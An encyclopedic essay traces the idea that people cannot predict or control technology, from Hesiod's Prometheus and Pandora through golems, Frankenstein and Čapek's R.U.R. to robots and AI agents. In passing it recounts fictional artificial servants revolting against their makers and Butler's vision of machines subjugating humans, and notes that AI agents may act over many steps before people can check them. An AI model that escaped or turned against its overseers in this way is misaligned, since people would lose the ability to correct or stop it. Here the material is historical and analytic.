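# Human inability to predict and control technology, from the Promethean myth to modern robotics

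## What does it mean to predict or control a technology?

People have long made things whose effects they did not foresee and could not control. Ancient Greek poets took up the theme in the myth of Prometheus, in which he steals fire for humankind and punishment follows. Philosophers, sociologists and engineers have since argued over how general the problem is, and in recent decades much of the argument has turned to robots and to software that acts with little supervision.

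Predicting a technology means saying in advance, with a stated level of confidence, what an artefact will do or what its use will cause. Controlling it means being able to keep the artefact, or the spread of the technology, within chosen limits, and to correct or stop it. People who say technology has "got out of hand" may mean that either prediction or control has failed, so it helps to specify which.

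### Three failures

A failure of foresight is a failure to predict a technology's consequences. Wikipedia's *Unintended consequences* (2002) gives the example of irrigation, which brings farmers water but can also spread schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. The canals may work as the engineers designed them, with gates that open and shut on command, but nobody considered what else would live in the water.

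By contrast, a driver whose brakes fail on a hill knows where the car is going but has lost control of it. This is a loss of control over a single artefact.

Control can also mean control over how widely a technology spreads. A plastic bag behaves predictably and any shopper can put it down, but no shopper or manufacturer decides how much plastic the world makes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* groups plastics with nuclear power and cars as technologies that people tried to steer, usually only after some damage had occurred.

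The three kinds of failure need different remedies. Research on waterborne parasites will not fix a faulty brake, and a perfect brake will not limit the number of cars. Some technologies, such as the car, have all three problems at once, which is probably why people so often treat the three as one.

A claim that humans control a technology must also specify which humans. In his essay *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (2019), Adam Elkus retells a security writer's story about Jessica, a teenager with an old hand-me-down laptop and no money for antivirus software. Through a run of bad luck, the laptop ends up recording her through its camera, microphone and keyboard without her knowledge. An engineer might say that the laptop is under control because it carries out its instructions, but Jessica does not control it. Elkus uses the story to widen the question of control beyond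 the contest between designer and machine that engineers tend to describe. He also asks who designed the technology, for whom, and who else has to live with it.

### Prediction without control, and control without prediction

Understanding something well enough to predict it does not guarantee the ability to control it. Astronomers can predict the time of an eclipse many years ahead but cannot hurry or delay it. Nobody calls this a failure because, as Winner (1977) explains in *Autonomous Technology*, people are interested in finding that something is out of control only where they expected it to be in control, as they do with the things they make.

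A thermostat shows the reverse. It controls a room's temperature without anyone having to predict what will disturb it. A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heating on when its sensor's reading falls to 19.5 and off when it reaches 20.5. Engineers call this negative feedback, because each correction works against the deviation that triggered it. Nobody has to forecast the weather, the number of guests or whether a child will leave a window open, or work out what the temperature would have been without the thermostat.

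Feedback still requires foresight. Somebody must know that the heater warms the room, that it is strong enough for the coldest night, and that the sensor measures the right air. If the sensor is beside a hot lamp, the room goes cold even though the thermostat works correctly. The correction must also come in time. A room can be too cold for ten minutes without harm, but an error that kills somebody in the first second cannot be corrected. So control by feedback can replace detailed prediction only where errors show early and people can reverse them. Much of the later argument about technology concerns how often that condition holds.

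It is also possible to predict a technology's results without predicting its individual steps. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, one of the founders of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), discussed programs that learn to play a game better than the person who wrote them. In Elkus's account of the argument, a program can do this if the legal moves are knowable, an unambiguous measure scores a move as better or worse, and the program can adjust its moves to score higher. The programmer may predict with some confidence that the program will beat her, but she cannot say which move it will make on turn twenty. If she could always predict its moves, she could play as well as it does. She can still end the game by unplugging the machine. Calling the program simply "unpredictable" would leave out both her ability to predict the result and her control over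 whether the game continues.

### Unintended, unforeseen, unforeseeable

People usually call technology's surprises "unintended consequences", but the term is too broad. An effect is unintended if nobody was aiming at it, unforeseen if those who acted did not expect it, and unforeseeable if nobody with the knowledge of the time could have expected it.

A doctor who prescribes a drug does not intend the nausea it causes, but she expects it and judges the cure worth the discomfort. Technology often has effects that are likewise unintended but foreseen. These are easy to overlook because people commonly use "unintended" to mean that nobody knew. Wikipedia defines unintended consequences as outcomes that are "not intended or foreseen", which excludes the nausea. The sociologist Robert K. Merton, who wrote the classic article on the subject in 1936, used the word "unanticipated".

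Whether a harm is described as foreseen, foreseeable or unforeseeable affects how to judge the technology's makers. If they foresaw the harm, they made a trade, and the question is whether it was fair and who agreed to it. If they could have foreseen it but did not, the question is why they did not look. "Nobody could have known" works as an excuse only if the harm was unforeseeable. *Unintended by Design*, a paper on the political uses of the phrase "unintended consequences", argues that people use such talk to dismiss ethical and political concerns about the design of technology. Even if this is not true in every case, it is a good reason to ask each time what the makers expected.

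Whether a harm was unforeseeable or merely unforeseen depends on what was known at the time. A canal builder could not have foreseen an outbreak of schistosomiasis before anyone had connected the disease with freshwater snails, but an engineer digging the same canal today could. The distinction is also hard to draw afterwards, because a danger looks obvious once it has happened and because knowledge in one profession may never reach another. If a parasitologist knew of the risk and the canal builder did not, the outbreak was still foreseeable.

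These problems are worse for new devices than for familiar ones. The encyclopedia entry *Unintended Consequences* points out that an innovation is by definition new, so it is likely to involve unknowns, and people may use it in ways nobody planned. Merton gave more ordinary reasons for unintended consequences. People have to act before they are certain, they have limited time and energy to find out more, and their interests bias what they see. They can also be good, but an unexpected benefit is still a failure of foresight.

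### Two senses of "autonomous"

The word "autonomous" has caused a lot of trouble in this subject. In robotics it has a modest meaning that doesn't imply free will. *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), a draft revision from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". Autonomy comes in degrees. In what ISO calls semi-autonomous mode, a person and a program steer at the same time, and either may override the other, as when the person changes direction or the program avoids a collision. Even a robot in fully autonomous mode may be doing very little; the draft's example is a service robot waiting for a command.

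In social criticism, "autonomous" has a much broader meaning. Winner uses "autonomous technology" for the belief that technology as a whole is no longer under human direction and follows its own course. He took the idea mainly from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, who wrote of *la technique*, the totality of rational and efficient methods in every field of life. Winner explains that "autonomous" comes from politics and morals, where it means living under no law but one's own. Immanuel Kant applied it to the human will. Applied to technology, it implies that no outside law governs technical development, not even the human will, which people had expected to govern it. That is why Ellul thought that human beings lose whatever autonomy technique gains.

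A machine can be autonomous in the roboticist's sense while people still control the technology. A robot vacuum cleaner navigates a room by itself, but a parliament could ban its sale next year. People can also fail to control a technology whose machines have almost no autonomy. For most of the twentieth century every car had a driver, yet cars are one of the standard examples of a technology that people tried to control too late. Proof that robots act without supervision therefore doesn't show that technical development has escaped human control, and a well-behaved robot isn't evidence against Ellul's claim that it has.

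Critics of the idea that technology is out of control don't always address the same claim. The political theorist George Kateb, whom Winner quotes, scoffed at the idea that machines would develop a volition of their own and make servants of their makers. His objection applies to some novels but not to Ellul, whose thesis concerns the whole body of technical methods and doesn't require machines to have a will. Seymour Melman, a critic of the American arms industry, made a stronger objection when he argued that people may be captives, but only of other people, and that talk of runaway weapons distracts from those who order them. Winner granted that such criticisms make a great deal of sense. According to the encyclopedia entry *Autonomous Technology*, he considered technology only "semiautonomous" because people had let it drift. Whether even this weaker claim is right is a historical question,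 which evidence about how robots behave cannot settle.

In *Ethics and Robotics*, Capurro (2007) asked what happens to the meaning of "autonomy" when robotics and philosophy borrow the word from each other. He also complained that artificial intelligence researchers speak sloppily of a machine's experience, emotion and decisions, as though it were a person.

### Robots, learning robots and AI agents

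The current ISO standard, *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with a degree of autonomy, which moves around, handles objects or positions them. The 2025 draft keeps this definition. It is narrower than everyday usage, since the draft classes a remotely operated manipulator as a "robotic device" that lacks some characteristic of a robot. It also doesn't require a robot to look human, whereas the Czech playwright Karel Čapek, who brought the word into use, imagined humanlike artificial workers.

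Even a robot that does not learn can surprise the person beside it. Suppose an industrial arm must move its hand in a straight line at constant speed. The controller has to convert the desired velocity of the hand, *v*, into joint velocities, *q̇*, using the relation *v* = *J q̇*, where *J* is a matrix (the Jacobian) that depends on the arm's current posture. In some postures, which engineers call singularities, *J* loses rank, which means there is a direction in which no combination of joint movements can move the hand. Close to such a posture, moving the hand even slowly in that direction requires very high joint speeds. ISO notes that these speeds can be unexpected to an operator. But an engineer who knows the arm's geometry can calculate beforehand where they will occur, so whether the movement is predictable depends on what the person knows.

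A learning robot's behaviour depends on rules it has inferred from data or experience, as well as on rules its programmers wrote. Predicting what it will do therefore requires knowing what it has learned, in addition to its written program and present sensor readings. In *Learning robots and human responsibility*, Marino and Tamburrini (2006) illustrate the difficulty with the user manual. A buyer would like the manual to guarantee that the robot will behave in a certain way under normal conditions, but the makers may be unable to offer this guarantee because they may not be able to predict exactly what the robot will do in the homes and offices where it is meant to work. Marino and Tamburrini disagree with the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who had argued in 2004 that this creates a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can justly answer for some of the harm.

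An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. It has no arms or wheels, so it is not a robot by the standard's definition. In 2007, Capurro doubted that one could draw a clear border between robots and software agents, which he called softbots, because software agents also affect the physical world. How well people can predict an agent depends on how many steps it takes between human checks. Marino and Tamburrini warned that robots and software agents can complete complicated planning before any observer can understand what is going on. Software is also harder to control because it is easy to copy. A faulty program may be running in a thousand places within hours, unlike a faulty robot arm on a factory floor. Losing control of an artefact then becomes hard to distinguish from losing control of its spread.

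### The tradition in dates

The tradition begins in Greek poetry with Hesiod (about 700 BC) and *Prometheus Bound* (fifth century BC). Its stories of artificial servants include Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) and Čapek's play *R.U.R.* *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility* (The New Atlantis, 2011) dates the play's premiere to 25 January 1921, in Prague. Thomas Carlyle (1829) and Samuel Butler (1863) wrote in the industrial age, and Ellul (1954), Günther Anders (1956) and Winner (1977) in the nuclear age. Wiener's books on cybernetics appeared between 1948 and 1964. Veruggio and Operto (2010), in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, date robot ethics from 2004. Tamburrini (2009), in *Robot ethics*, treated it as a branch of applied ethics. By 2026 the tradition had extended to AI agents.

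## What did the Prometheus story say about the price of fire?

The two oldest surviving versions of the Prometheus story are by the same poet, and in both a god punishes mankind for gaining fire. The fire itself harms no one. Later writers changed what people gained and lost, and only gradually turned the story into one about the side effects of technology.

### A price set by Zeus

In the *Theogony*, a poem about the origins of the gods, Hesiod begins the story with a quarrel over meat (lines 535–557). Gods and men have met at Mecone, where Prometheus, the clever son of the Titan Iapetus, divides an ox between them. He hides the meat under the animal's stomach and covers the bare bones with shining fat, then invites Zeus to choose. Zeus takes the bones, but Hesiod insists that Zeus had noticed the trick and was already planning harm for mankind. Zeus then refuses to give men fire (562–564),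 and Prometheus steals it in a hollow fennel stalk (565–567). Giant fennel can carry fire this way because its pith smoulders slowly inside the rind.

Zeus chains Prometheus and sends an eagle to eat his liver, which grows back every night (521–525). To punish men, he has the smith god Hephaestus form the first woman from earth "as the price of fire" (570). This poem doesn't name her or mention a jar. Hesiod is openly hostile to her descendants and compares them to drones eating what the bees have gathered. He adds that a man who avoids marriage also suffers, because nobody looks after him in old age and his relatives divide up his property (590–607).

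The punishment is harsher when Hesiod retells the story in *Works and Days*. Here Zeus hides people's livelihood as well as fire. If he had not, one day's work would feed a person for a year, and people could put away the rudder and let the ploughed fields run to waste (42–49). Hesiod treats ploughing and seafaring as part of the punishment, because people need them only when food is hard to get, though a modern reader would count them among the benefits of technology.

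After the theft, Zeus laughs and promises men an evil that they will welcome (57–59). Hephaestus makes a woman from earth and water, Athena teaches her to weave, Aphrodite gives her charm and Hermes gives her a deceitful nature. Hermes names her Pandora, because all the gods gave her a gift, and takes her to Prometheus's brother Epimetheus. Until then people had lived without hard toil or disease, but she lifts the lid of a great jar and lets out the evils (90–95). The jar became a box in 1508, when Erasmus of Rotterdam used the Latin word for a small box in his retelling.

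Diseases now come to people silently, by day and night, because Zeus took away the diseases' voices (102–104). This is the closest Hesiod comes to describing a hidden consequence of fire, and Zeus hid it deliberately.

Only hope stays in the jar, where the lid stops it by Zeus's will (96–99). Hesiod does not say whether this is good or bad for people. If the jar keeps hope for people, as a grain jar keeps food for a household, they still have it. But the evils had to leave the jar before they could affect anybody, so hope may be useless while it stays inside. The Greek word *elpis* can also mean expectation, including the expectation of trouble. If it means that here, Zeus has kept people from seeing trouble coming, which would fit well with the silent diseases.

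### The warning that Epimetheus forgot

Hesiod gives limited support to the now common use of Pandora's jar as an image of unforeseen consequences. In both poems he uses the phrase *anti pyros*, "in return for fire", which describes an exchange, and Zeus imposes that exchange. A more generous Zeus could have let people have fire for nothing. Hesiod never suggests in either poem that cooking or metalwork makes people ill.

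The harm was also foreseeable by the definitions in the previous section, and Prometheus had foreseen it. He had told his brother Epimetheus never to accept a gift from Zeus, but to send it back in case it hurt mankind (86–88). The decision, however, fell to Epimetheus, who forgot the warning, took the gift and understood only when the evil was already his. Pezzani, in a commentary on *Hesiod 'Works and Days' 54-105*, points out that the verb "he understood" stands at the end of line 89, so that understanding comes last in the verse, as it does in the story.

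The best evidence for the modern reading is Zeus's remark that Prometheus is glad to have stolen fire, though it will be a plague to him and to men to come (55–56). Prometheus may not have foreseen all the consequences of the theft. But failing to predict Zeus's revenge is different from failing to predict what fire will do.

Greek writers took the name Prometheus to mean "forethought" and that of his brother Epimetheus to mean "afterthought", although the real origin of Prometheus's name is uncertain. In their translation in *Myths of the Greek and Roman Gods*, S. Ahmed and A. Rappold give Prometheus "pre-planning" and Epimetheus "hindsight".

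In *Gods and Robots* (2018), the historian of ancient science Adrienne Mayor emphasizes that Pandora was manufactured and reads her as an artificial being. Mayor has also compared her to an AI agent whose mission is to enter the human world and release the contents of the jar. The text supports reading Pandora as artificial, since Hephaestus puts a human voice and human strength into the clay, and Hermes adds speech and a character.

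The comparison has weaknesses, though. In the *Theogony* all women descend from the first one, and Hesiod is plainly complaining about wives. Unlike Frankenstein's creature, Pandora never escapes her maker's control, and she does exactly what Zeus wants. The people who receive her lack control, like the teenager with the laptop in Adam Elkus's story.

### Blind hopes

*Prometheus Bound*, a tragedy of the fifth century BC, tells the story without Pandora, the jar or the ox. The play is traditionally credited to Aeschylus, but most modern scholars attribute it to an unknown playwright. It opens with Hephaestus reluctantly fastening Prometheus to a cliff in Scythia on Zeus's orders. Prometheus explains that he alone dared to oppose Zeus's plan to destroy mankind and create a new race (228–243).

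When the chorus asks whether he did anything else, Prometheus says he stopped mortals from foreseeing their doom by giving them "blind hopes" (250–252). A translator's note in another text of *Prometheus Bound* explains that "doom" here means death. The chorus calls this gift a great benefit, and Prometheus then adds that he also gave people fire. In a related story in Plato's *Gorgias* (523d), Zeus has Prometheus take away people's advance knowledge of their deaths.

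Nobody in the play treats this loss of foresight as the price of fire, though a reader could. Prometheus gives people both the hopes and the fire, and the chorus speaks of the hopes as a cure. The two gifts may still be connected. A woman who knew she would die next spring might see little point in starting a house that would take two years to build. If so, people can make full use of the arts only because they do not know when they will die. This explanation would account for the order in which Prometheus lists his gifts, though the play does not give it.

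People lost their foresight of death, but many of the arts that Prometheus says he taught them in lines 436–506 are methods of prediction. They had lived in sunless caves like ants, with no reliable sign of winter, spring or summer, until he taught them to watch the stars rise and set. He also gave them numbers, writing, draught animals, ships, medicine and metals, and he spends much of his speech on ways to read the future from dreams, the flight of birds and the entrails of sacrificed animals.

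In this play, Prometheus is the one who suffers for fire. His foresight is uneven. He claims that no suffering can reach him unforeseen (100–103), but later admits that he did wrong knowingly without expecting to waste away on a cliff (265–270). Power, one of Zeus's servants, jokes that the gods gave him the wrong name, since he now needs forethought to get himself free (82–87). Prometheus knows that he will escape one day, but only after long torture, and he cannot bring the day forward because, as he says, "Skill is weaker by far than Necessity" (511–514).

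### Technical skill without political skill

In Plato's *Protagoras*, the famous teacher Protagoras tells Socrates the story (320c–322d). The gods mould the first living creatures and ask the brothers Prometheus and Epimetheus to equip them. Epimetheus begs to hand out the abilities himself and have Prometheus inspect the result. He balances the abilities, giving speed to weak animals but not to strong ones, wings or burrows to small ones, and many young to those that others eat. But he uses up all the abilities on the animals and leaves humans naked and unarmed.

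Of these Greek versions, this one comes closest to describing an unintended consequence in the modern sense. Nobody wants humans to be helpless, and no god makes them helpless as a punishment. Epimetheus makes sure that no species will die out, but he does not keep track of how many abilities he has left to give. Prometheus inspects the work on the day humans are due to emerge, when it is too late to correct it. He improvises by stealing technical skill from Hephaestus and Athena, together with the fire that people need to use it.

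With these gifts people make houses, clothes and shoes and grow food. But they live apart, and wild animals kill them because they lack the art of war, which Protagoras counts as part of political skill. When they gather in cities for safety, they wrong one another, scatter and begin to die again. Technical skill cannot prevent the attacks or the injustice, though it causes neither. People lack political wisdom, which Zeus keeps in a guarded citadel that Prometheus could not enter.

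Zeus, afraid that the human race will perish, sends Hermes to give people respect and a sense of right. Hermes asks whether he should give them to only a few people, as with medicine, since one doctor can serve many patients. Zeus tells him to give them to everybody, because cities cannot exist if only a few people have them. He adds a law that anyone who cannot share in them must die.

Modern writers on technology tend to use the first half of this story. Ryan (2018), in *Technology Serving Humanity*, cites it to argue that managing technology well takes wisdom. His quotation ends with Prometheus on trial for theft, before Zeus sends Hermes to give people the political wisdom they lack. Plato's Protagoras includes that second half, and his purpose is optimistic. *Cheaters Win When They Make the Rules*, a study of his ethics, explains that he is answering Socrates's claim that nobody can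 teach virtue, and that he uses the myth to argue that everyone can learn right from wrong.

Protagoras also uses the myth to explain why the Athenians take advice on crafts only from experts but listen to everybody on questions of justice (322d–323a). He does not consider decisions that involve both, such as whether to allow a dangerous new craft. That decision depends on how the craft works and on what citizens owe one another, and the myth does not show how to combine the two kinds of advice.

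### From punishment to side effect

At least one ancient story placed the danger in fire itself rather than in a god's punishment. Plutarch, writing around AD 100, describes a satyr who sees fire for the first time and wants to kiss it. Prometheus warns him that he will lose his beard. Plutarch comments that fire burns whoever touches it but gives light and heat, and serves every craft for those who have learned to use it. The harm in this story is small and immediate, so a person could learn about it from a single burn.

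A larger change came in 1609, when the English statesman and philosopher Francis Bacon interpreted the Greek myths as allegories in *The Wisdom of the Ancients*. In his chapter on Prometheus, Pandora stands for pleasure and sensual desire, which grow stronger once fire has brought people the arts and luxury. Bacon thinks this is why the god of fire made her. He also traces wars, civil disturbances and tyrannies to these desires. In his reading, the harm comes from how people live once they have fire, and no longer from Zeus's revenge.

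Two English writers later made the causal chain more specific. In *The Return to Nature* (1811), the vegetarian John Frank Newton read the theft of fire as the beginning of cooked meat, and the poet Percy Shelley repeated the idea in *A Vindication of Natural Diet* (1813). On their account, cooking made meat palatable, meat made people ill, and the bird at Prometheus's liver represents disease. Their medical reasoning is poor, but it has the structure of the modern reading, in which people adopt a useful technique that, through a chain of ordinary causes, harms them in ways they did not intend. The modern reading seems to have developed in stages, without a single inventor. By 1956 Günther Anders could call the gap between what people make and their ability to imagine its effects "Promethean" without mentioning a punishment.

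Bacon also treated the brothers as two types of person. The followers of Epimetheus do not look far ahead, so they run into hardships they could have avoided, but in the meantime they enjoy themselves and have pleasant hopes. The followers of Prometheus avoid many misfortunes through caution, but they give up pleasures and torment themselves with worry. Bacon took the bird that eats Prometheus's liver to represent this worry.

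Mayor similarly uses the names for present-day attitudes to AI. People who try to think through its dangers in advance are like Prometheus, while those who accept it for its immediate benefits and expect to handle problems later are like Epimetheus. The labels are useful but can easily confuse, because "Promethean" ambition in ordinary English usually means Prometheus's boldness in taking the fire rather than his foresight.

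### Phaethon, Icarus and Daedalus

Other Greek myths concern people who use a power that exceeds their skill. The best-known versions of two of them are in the *Metamorphoses* of the Roman poet Ovid, from about AD 8. In one, Phaethon asks his father, the Sun, to let him drive his chariot for a day. His father explains the dangers at length but cannot refuse, because he has sworn to grant any wish. The horses feel that their load is too light and leave the track, and the earth burns until Jupiter kills Phaethon with a thunderbolt. Phaethon lacks both knowledge and control. Ovid writes that he does not know where the road is and could not make the horses obey even if he did (2.169–170).

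The craftsman Daedalus correctly predicts the danger of his invention but cannot control how his son uses it. He makes wings from feathers and wax so that he and his son Icarus can escape from Crete. He warns Icarus that spray will weigh the feathers down if he flies too low and that the sun will burn them if he flies too high (8.203–206). Icarus climbs, the wax melts and he drowns, while Daedalus lands safely on wings of the same design.

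In a separate chapter, Bacon uses Daedalus to represent the mechanical arts. Daedalus helped the queen of Crete mate with a bull, built the labyrinth that held their monstrous offspring, the Minotaur, and then supplied the thread that led a visitor out. Bacon concludes that the same arts can both cause harm and remedy it. People owe them much of the comfort of life, but also poisons, guns and other means of destruction, which he considers crueller than the Minotaur. He thinks the arts can usually, but perhaps not always, undo the damage they cause.

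Bacon doubted that prohibition works. King Minos hunts Daedalus, who finds shelter wherever he goes, and Bacon compares this to laws that ban an art and only drive it into hiding. Studer (1998), in *Francis Bacon on the Political Dangers of Scientific Progress*, uses this chapter to argue that Bacon promoted science but was not naive about its uses. According to Studer, Bacon considered many of the methods people now propose for controlling science bad politics and rejected them.

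Bacon expected forbidden arts to eventually fall out of favour, as Icarus fell from the sky, mainly because they do not work as promised. This is plausible for astrology, one of the arts he had in mind, because astrology does not work. But guns do work, and Bacon gives no reason to expect people to lose interest in them.

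## How did stories of artificial servants add the loss of control?

The wings that Daedalus made for Icarus worked only when someone wore them. Greek poets also imagined objects that moved and worked by themselves, and the servants in the oldest of these stories never disobey or harm anyone. Later storytellers added the danger and disagreed about where it comes from.

### Servants that only obey

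In Homer's *Iliad*, nothing goes wrong with the artificial servants of Hephaestus, the smith god who makes Pandora in Hesiod's poems. He is finishing twenty tripods with golden wheels, which can roll to the gods' assembly and back by themselves. Women made of gold, with minds, voices and strength, attend the lame god as he walks. When he makes armour for Achilles, he gives orders to twenty bellows, and they blow hard or gently as the work requires.

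These servants are highly autonomous in the roboticist's sense, since they work without step-by-step direction. *Surveillance, Companionship, and Entertainment*, an essay in The MIT Press Reader, describes them as lacking autonomy because they exist only to serve the desires of gods or people, but it uses the word in its moral sense. Hephaestus's tripods, for example, choose their own route, but he decides whether they make the trip.

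Aristotle's *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, uses the tripods in an argument about slavery. A ship's pilot has a lifeless tool, the rudder, and a living one, the look-out man, and Aristotle classes a slave as a living tool too. He argues that if every tool could do its own work, "obeying or anticipating the will of others", so that shuttles wove cloth unaided, master craftsmen would need no servants and masters would need no slaves. He was not predicting such tools or hoping to free anyone, and in the next chapter he argues that some people are slaves by nature.

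A tool that obeys does what its owner said, but it has to anticipate to do everything its owner wants, including what the owner forgot to mention. Several later stories depend on a servant that can obey but not anticipate. Aristotle's comparison also puts the self-working tool in the slave's place, and Greek masters knew that slaves could run away or rebel. Later writers worried that tools might do the same, though Aristotle did not.

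### An enemy finds the weak point

Talos, a bronze giant, guards Crete by running round the island three times a day and throwing rocks at approaching ships. The fullest of the ancient accounts collected in Theoi's *Talos* comes from the *Argonautica*, an epic that Apollonius of Rhodes wrote in the third century BC. In it, Talos has a single weakness, a vein under thin skin at his ankle. When the Argonauts, a band of Greek heroes, try to land, the witch Medea has them hold their ship out of range and bewitches Talos's eyes from the deck. As he lifts rocks to throw, he grazes his ankle on a sharp stone. His ichor, the fluid that immortals have for blood, runs out like molten lead, and he falls.

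Talos never turns against the Cretans, and he dies while still guarding them. They lose control of their defences because an outsider finds a flaw. In another version, Medea promises to make Talos immortal and then pulls out the bronze stud that closes his vein. The trick works only because Talos can understand a promise and wants what she offers. A guard with a mind can do more than a wall, but an outsider can also deceive him.

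Apollonius presents Talos as the last survivor of a race of bronze men, not as a machine. Writers who call Talos an early robot rely on other accounts, in which Hephaestus made him.

### An order with no way to stop it

The story of the sorcerer's apprentice goes back to Lucian's *Philopseudes sive incredulus*, a comic dialogue of the second century AD. In it, Eucrates describes travelling in Egypt with a magician, Pancrates. Pancrates would dress a broom or a pestle in clothes and say a spell over it, and the object would fetch water, buy food and cook until he turned it back with another spell. Eucrates hid in a dark corner and overheard the first spell, which had only three syllables.

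The next day, while Pancrates was out, Eucrates told a pestle to carry water. When the jar was full, he ordered the pestle to stop and become a pestle again, but it kept carrying water until the house flooded. He cut it in two with an axe, and both halves began to carry water. Pancrates came back, turned them into wood and left Eucrates for good.

The pestle keeps fetching water after the jar is full, when a human servant would have known to stop. Unlike a thermostat, which compares the room's temperature with its setting, the pestle does not compare the water with any target. Eucrates then makes things worse with the axe because he doesn't know how the magic works. He tells his friends that he could still bring a pestle to life but not change it back. Lucian's narrator takes the story for one of many lies told that evening, so any warning Lucian intended was probably about liars.

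Goethe retold the story in his 1797 ballad, in which the apprentice enchants a broom to fill a bath. Eucrates never learned the second spell, whereas Goethe's apprentice learned the word that stops the broom but forgot it. In both versions the master ends the trouble at once, so someone who has learned all of the magic can control it. Training apprentices fully or keeping them away from the spells would prevent the trouble. Neither remedy would help with a servant that no master knew how to stop, the case that worried Norbert Wiener when he applied the tale to machines.

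### A servant that outgrows its maker

A golem is a figure, usually of clay, that comes to life through Jewish ritual. In the oldest text behind the legend, the created beings pose no danger and nobody punishes their makers. In this passage of the Babylonian Talmud (Sanhedrin 65b), reprinted in The Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025), the rabbi Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to the man, gets no answer and tells him to return to his dust. Two other rabbis create a calf every Sabbath eve and eat it.

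The story of the dangerous golem dates from seventeenth-century Poland. Christoph Arnold, a Christian writer, described it in a letter of 1674, which Culture.pl's *On The Trail of the Polish Golem* gives in translation. The golem is a small clay man that does the housework after its makers write *emet*, Hebrew for "truth", on its forehead. It grows every day until it is bigger than everyone in the house. Its makers then rub out the first letter, leaving *met*, "dead", and it collapses into clay. But Rabbi Elias of Chełm let his golem grow until he could no longer reach its forehead. He ordered it to take off his boots and rubbed out the letter when it bent down, and the falling clay crushed him.

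The rabbi's golem obeys him to the end, and the method of stopping it works. He knows that golems grow. His mistake is to wait until stopping it is dangerous, when a few weeks earlier he could have done it with his thumb. Later tellers softened the ending. In the version that Elias's descendant Jacob Emden wrote down in the eighteenth century, the rabbi escapes with cuts and bruises.

The most famous golem is the one supposedly made by Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague, who died in 1609. Lüdicke points out in *Legendary Prague* that nobody credited Loew with a golem until two hundred years later. *The Golem, the Ghost, and the Rose* (Dekel and Gurley, 2025) traces the story to an 1834 novel by Seligmann Kohn. Leopold Weisel's 1847 version then became the standard one, according to the University of Oregon's account of this research, *A folklore legend about power and its limits*. The golem as protector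 of the ghetto, now perhaps the most familiar kind, dates only from the early twentieth century.

Rabbi Loew brings his golem to life with a slip of paper bearing the name of God, and removes the paper every week before the Sabbath. One week he forgets, or comes too late, and the golem goes into a frenzy. The golem does not outgrow Loew, but he keeps control only if he removes the paper on time every week, whereas Elias could have acted on any of many days.

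Culture.pl also reports a family tradition from Drahichyn, in what is now Belarus, about a golem given a mistaken order. In the story, set around 1800, Rabbi Dovid Yafa had a golem that lit the stoves on the Sabbath, when religious law forbids Jews to light fires. To keep the law, he gave the golem its orders a day ahead. One week he made a mistake in the order, and the golem burned down the town. Presumably the Sabbath law also made it hard for him to correct the mistake in time.

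### A maker who walks away

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the student Victor Frankenstein builds a man and expects a new species to bless him as its creator. When the creature opens its eyes, he runs from the room in disgust. The creature wanders off and learns to speak and read by secretly watching a family, who drive it away when they see it. It later kills Victor's young brother.

Barthelmess and Furbach (2014), in *Do we need Asimov's Laws?*, stress that Frankenstein's creature is not violent at first and becomes a murderer because people refuse to accept it, whereas in several well-known films the cause is an error in its making. People would have treated a better-built creature the same way. "Loss of control" is a slightly misleading name for the failure, since Victor does not try to control or care for the creature until people have died.

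Victor does try once to predict the consequences of his work. The creature demands a female companion and promises to leave Europe with her. Victor agrees and starts work, but then reasons that she might refuse to honour a promise made before she existed, and that the pair might have children who would threaten humankind. He tears the unfinished body apart, and the creature takes revenge by killing his friend and then his bride. The creature had warned Victor that it would be there on his wedding night, but he assumed that it meant to kill him and did not foresee his bride's murder. Readers can fairly disagree about whether he was right to destroy the companion. He had good reasons, but his decision led to two deaths, and the novel never shows whether the disaster he feared would have happened.

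### Workers who revolt

Karel Čapek wrote *R.U.R.* in 1920, taking the word "robot" from the Czech *robota*, which means drudgery or forced labour. The Public Domain Review's *Frolicsome Engines* notes that his robots are closer to clones than to machines, because the factory grows them in vats.

Harry Domin, who manages the factory, hopes that robots will make goods so cheap that nobody has to work. This is Aristotle's hypothetical case put into practice. Customers buy robots by the million, governments use them as soldiers, and people stop having children. Domin's wife, Helena, pities the robots and persuades the company's physiologist, Dr Gall, to make some of them more human. The robots organise and kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. They then discover that they cannot reproduce and that Helena has burned the only instructions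 for making more.

Unlike the pestle and the golem of Chełm, these robots have their own aims and pursue them against their makers. Čapek lets the characters argue about the cause while they wait to die. Dr Gall blames the changes he made. Busman, who looks after the company's money, answers that Gall altered only a few robots and blames the number produced instead. He argues that the management never decided how many to make, because customer demand controlled output. In Busman's view, the company lost control of the spread of robots long before any robot disobeyed.

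Domin proposes a remedy too late. He wants every country to make robots of a different colour and language, so that they will hate one another and never unite. He has at least identified a real weakness. Because the robots are all alike, whatever persuades one to revolt is likely to persuade the rest.

### Machines that evolve past people

Samuel Butler imagined people losing control of machines without a revolt. In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, he argued in "Darwin among the Machines," a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants ever had. People were choosing the best machines and building improved ones from them, much as breeders do with cattle, and were coming to depend on them more with each improvement. He predicted that people would eventually become to machines what horses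 and dogs are to people, and that machines would probably treat us well because they would need us to look after them.

Every step here is voluntary. A mill owner who buys a better engine benefits, and no single purchase hands over control. Butler's letter is therefore the closest of these stories to what Winner calls "autonomous technology", in which technology as a whole escapes human control even though each machine works as intended. Butler ends by urging people to destroy every machine at once. He adds that if they cannot, their servitude has already begun.

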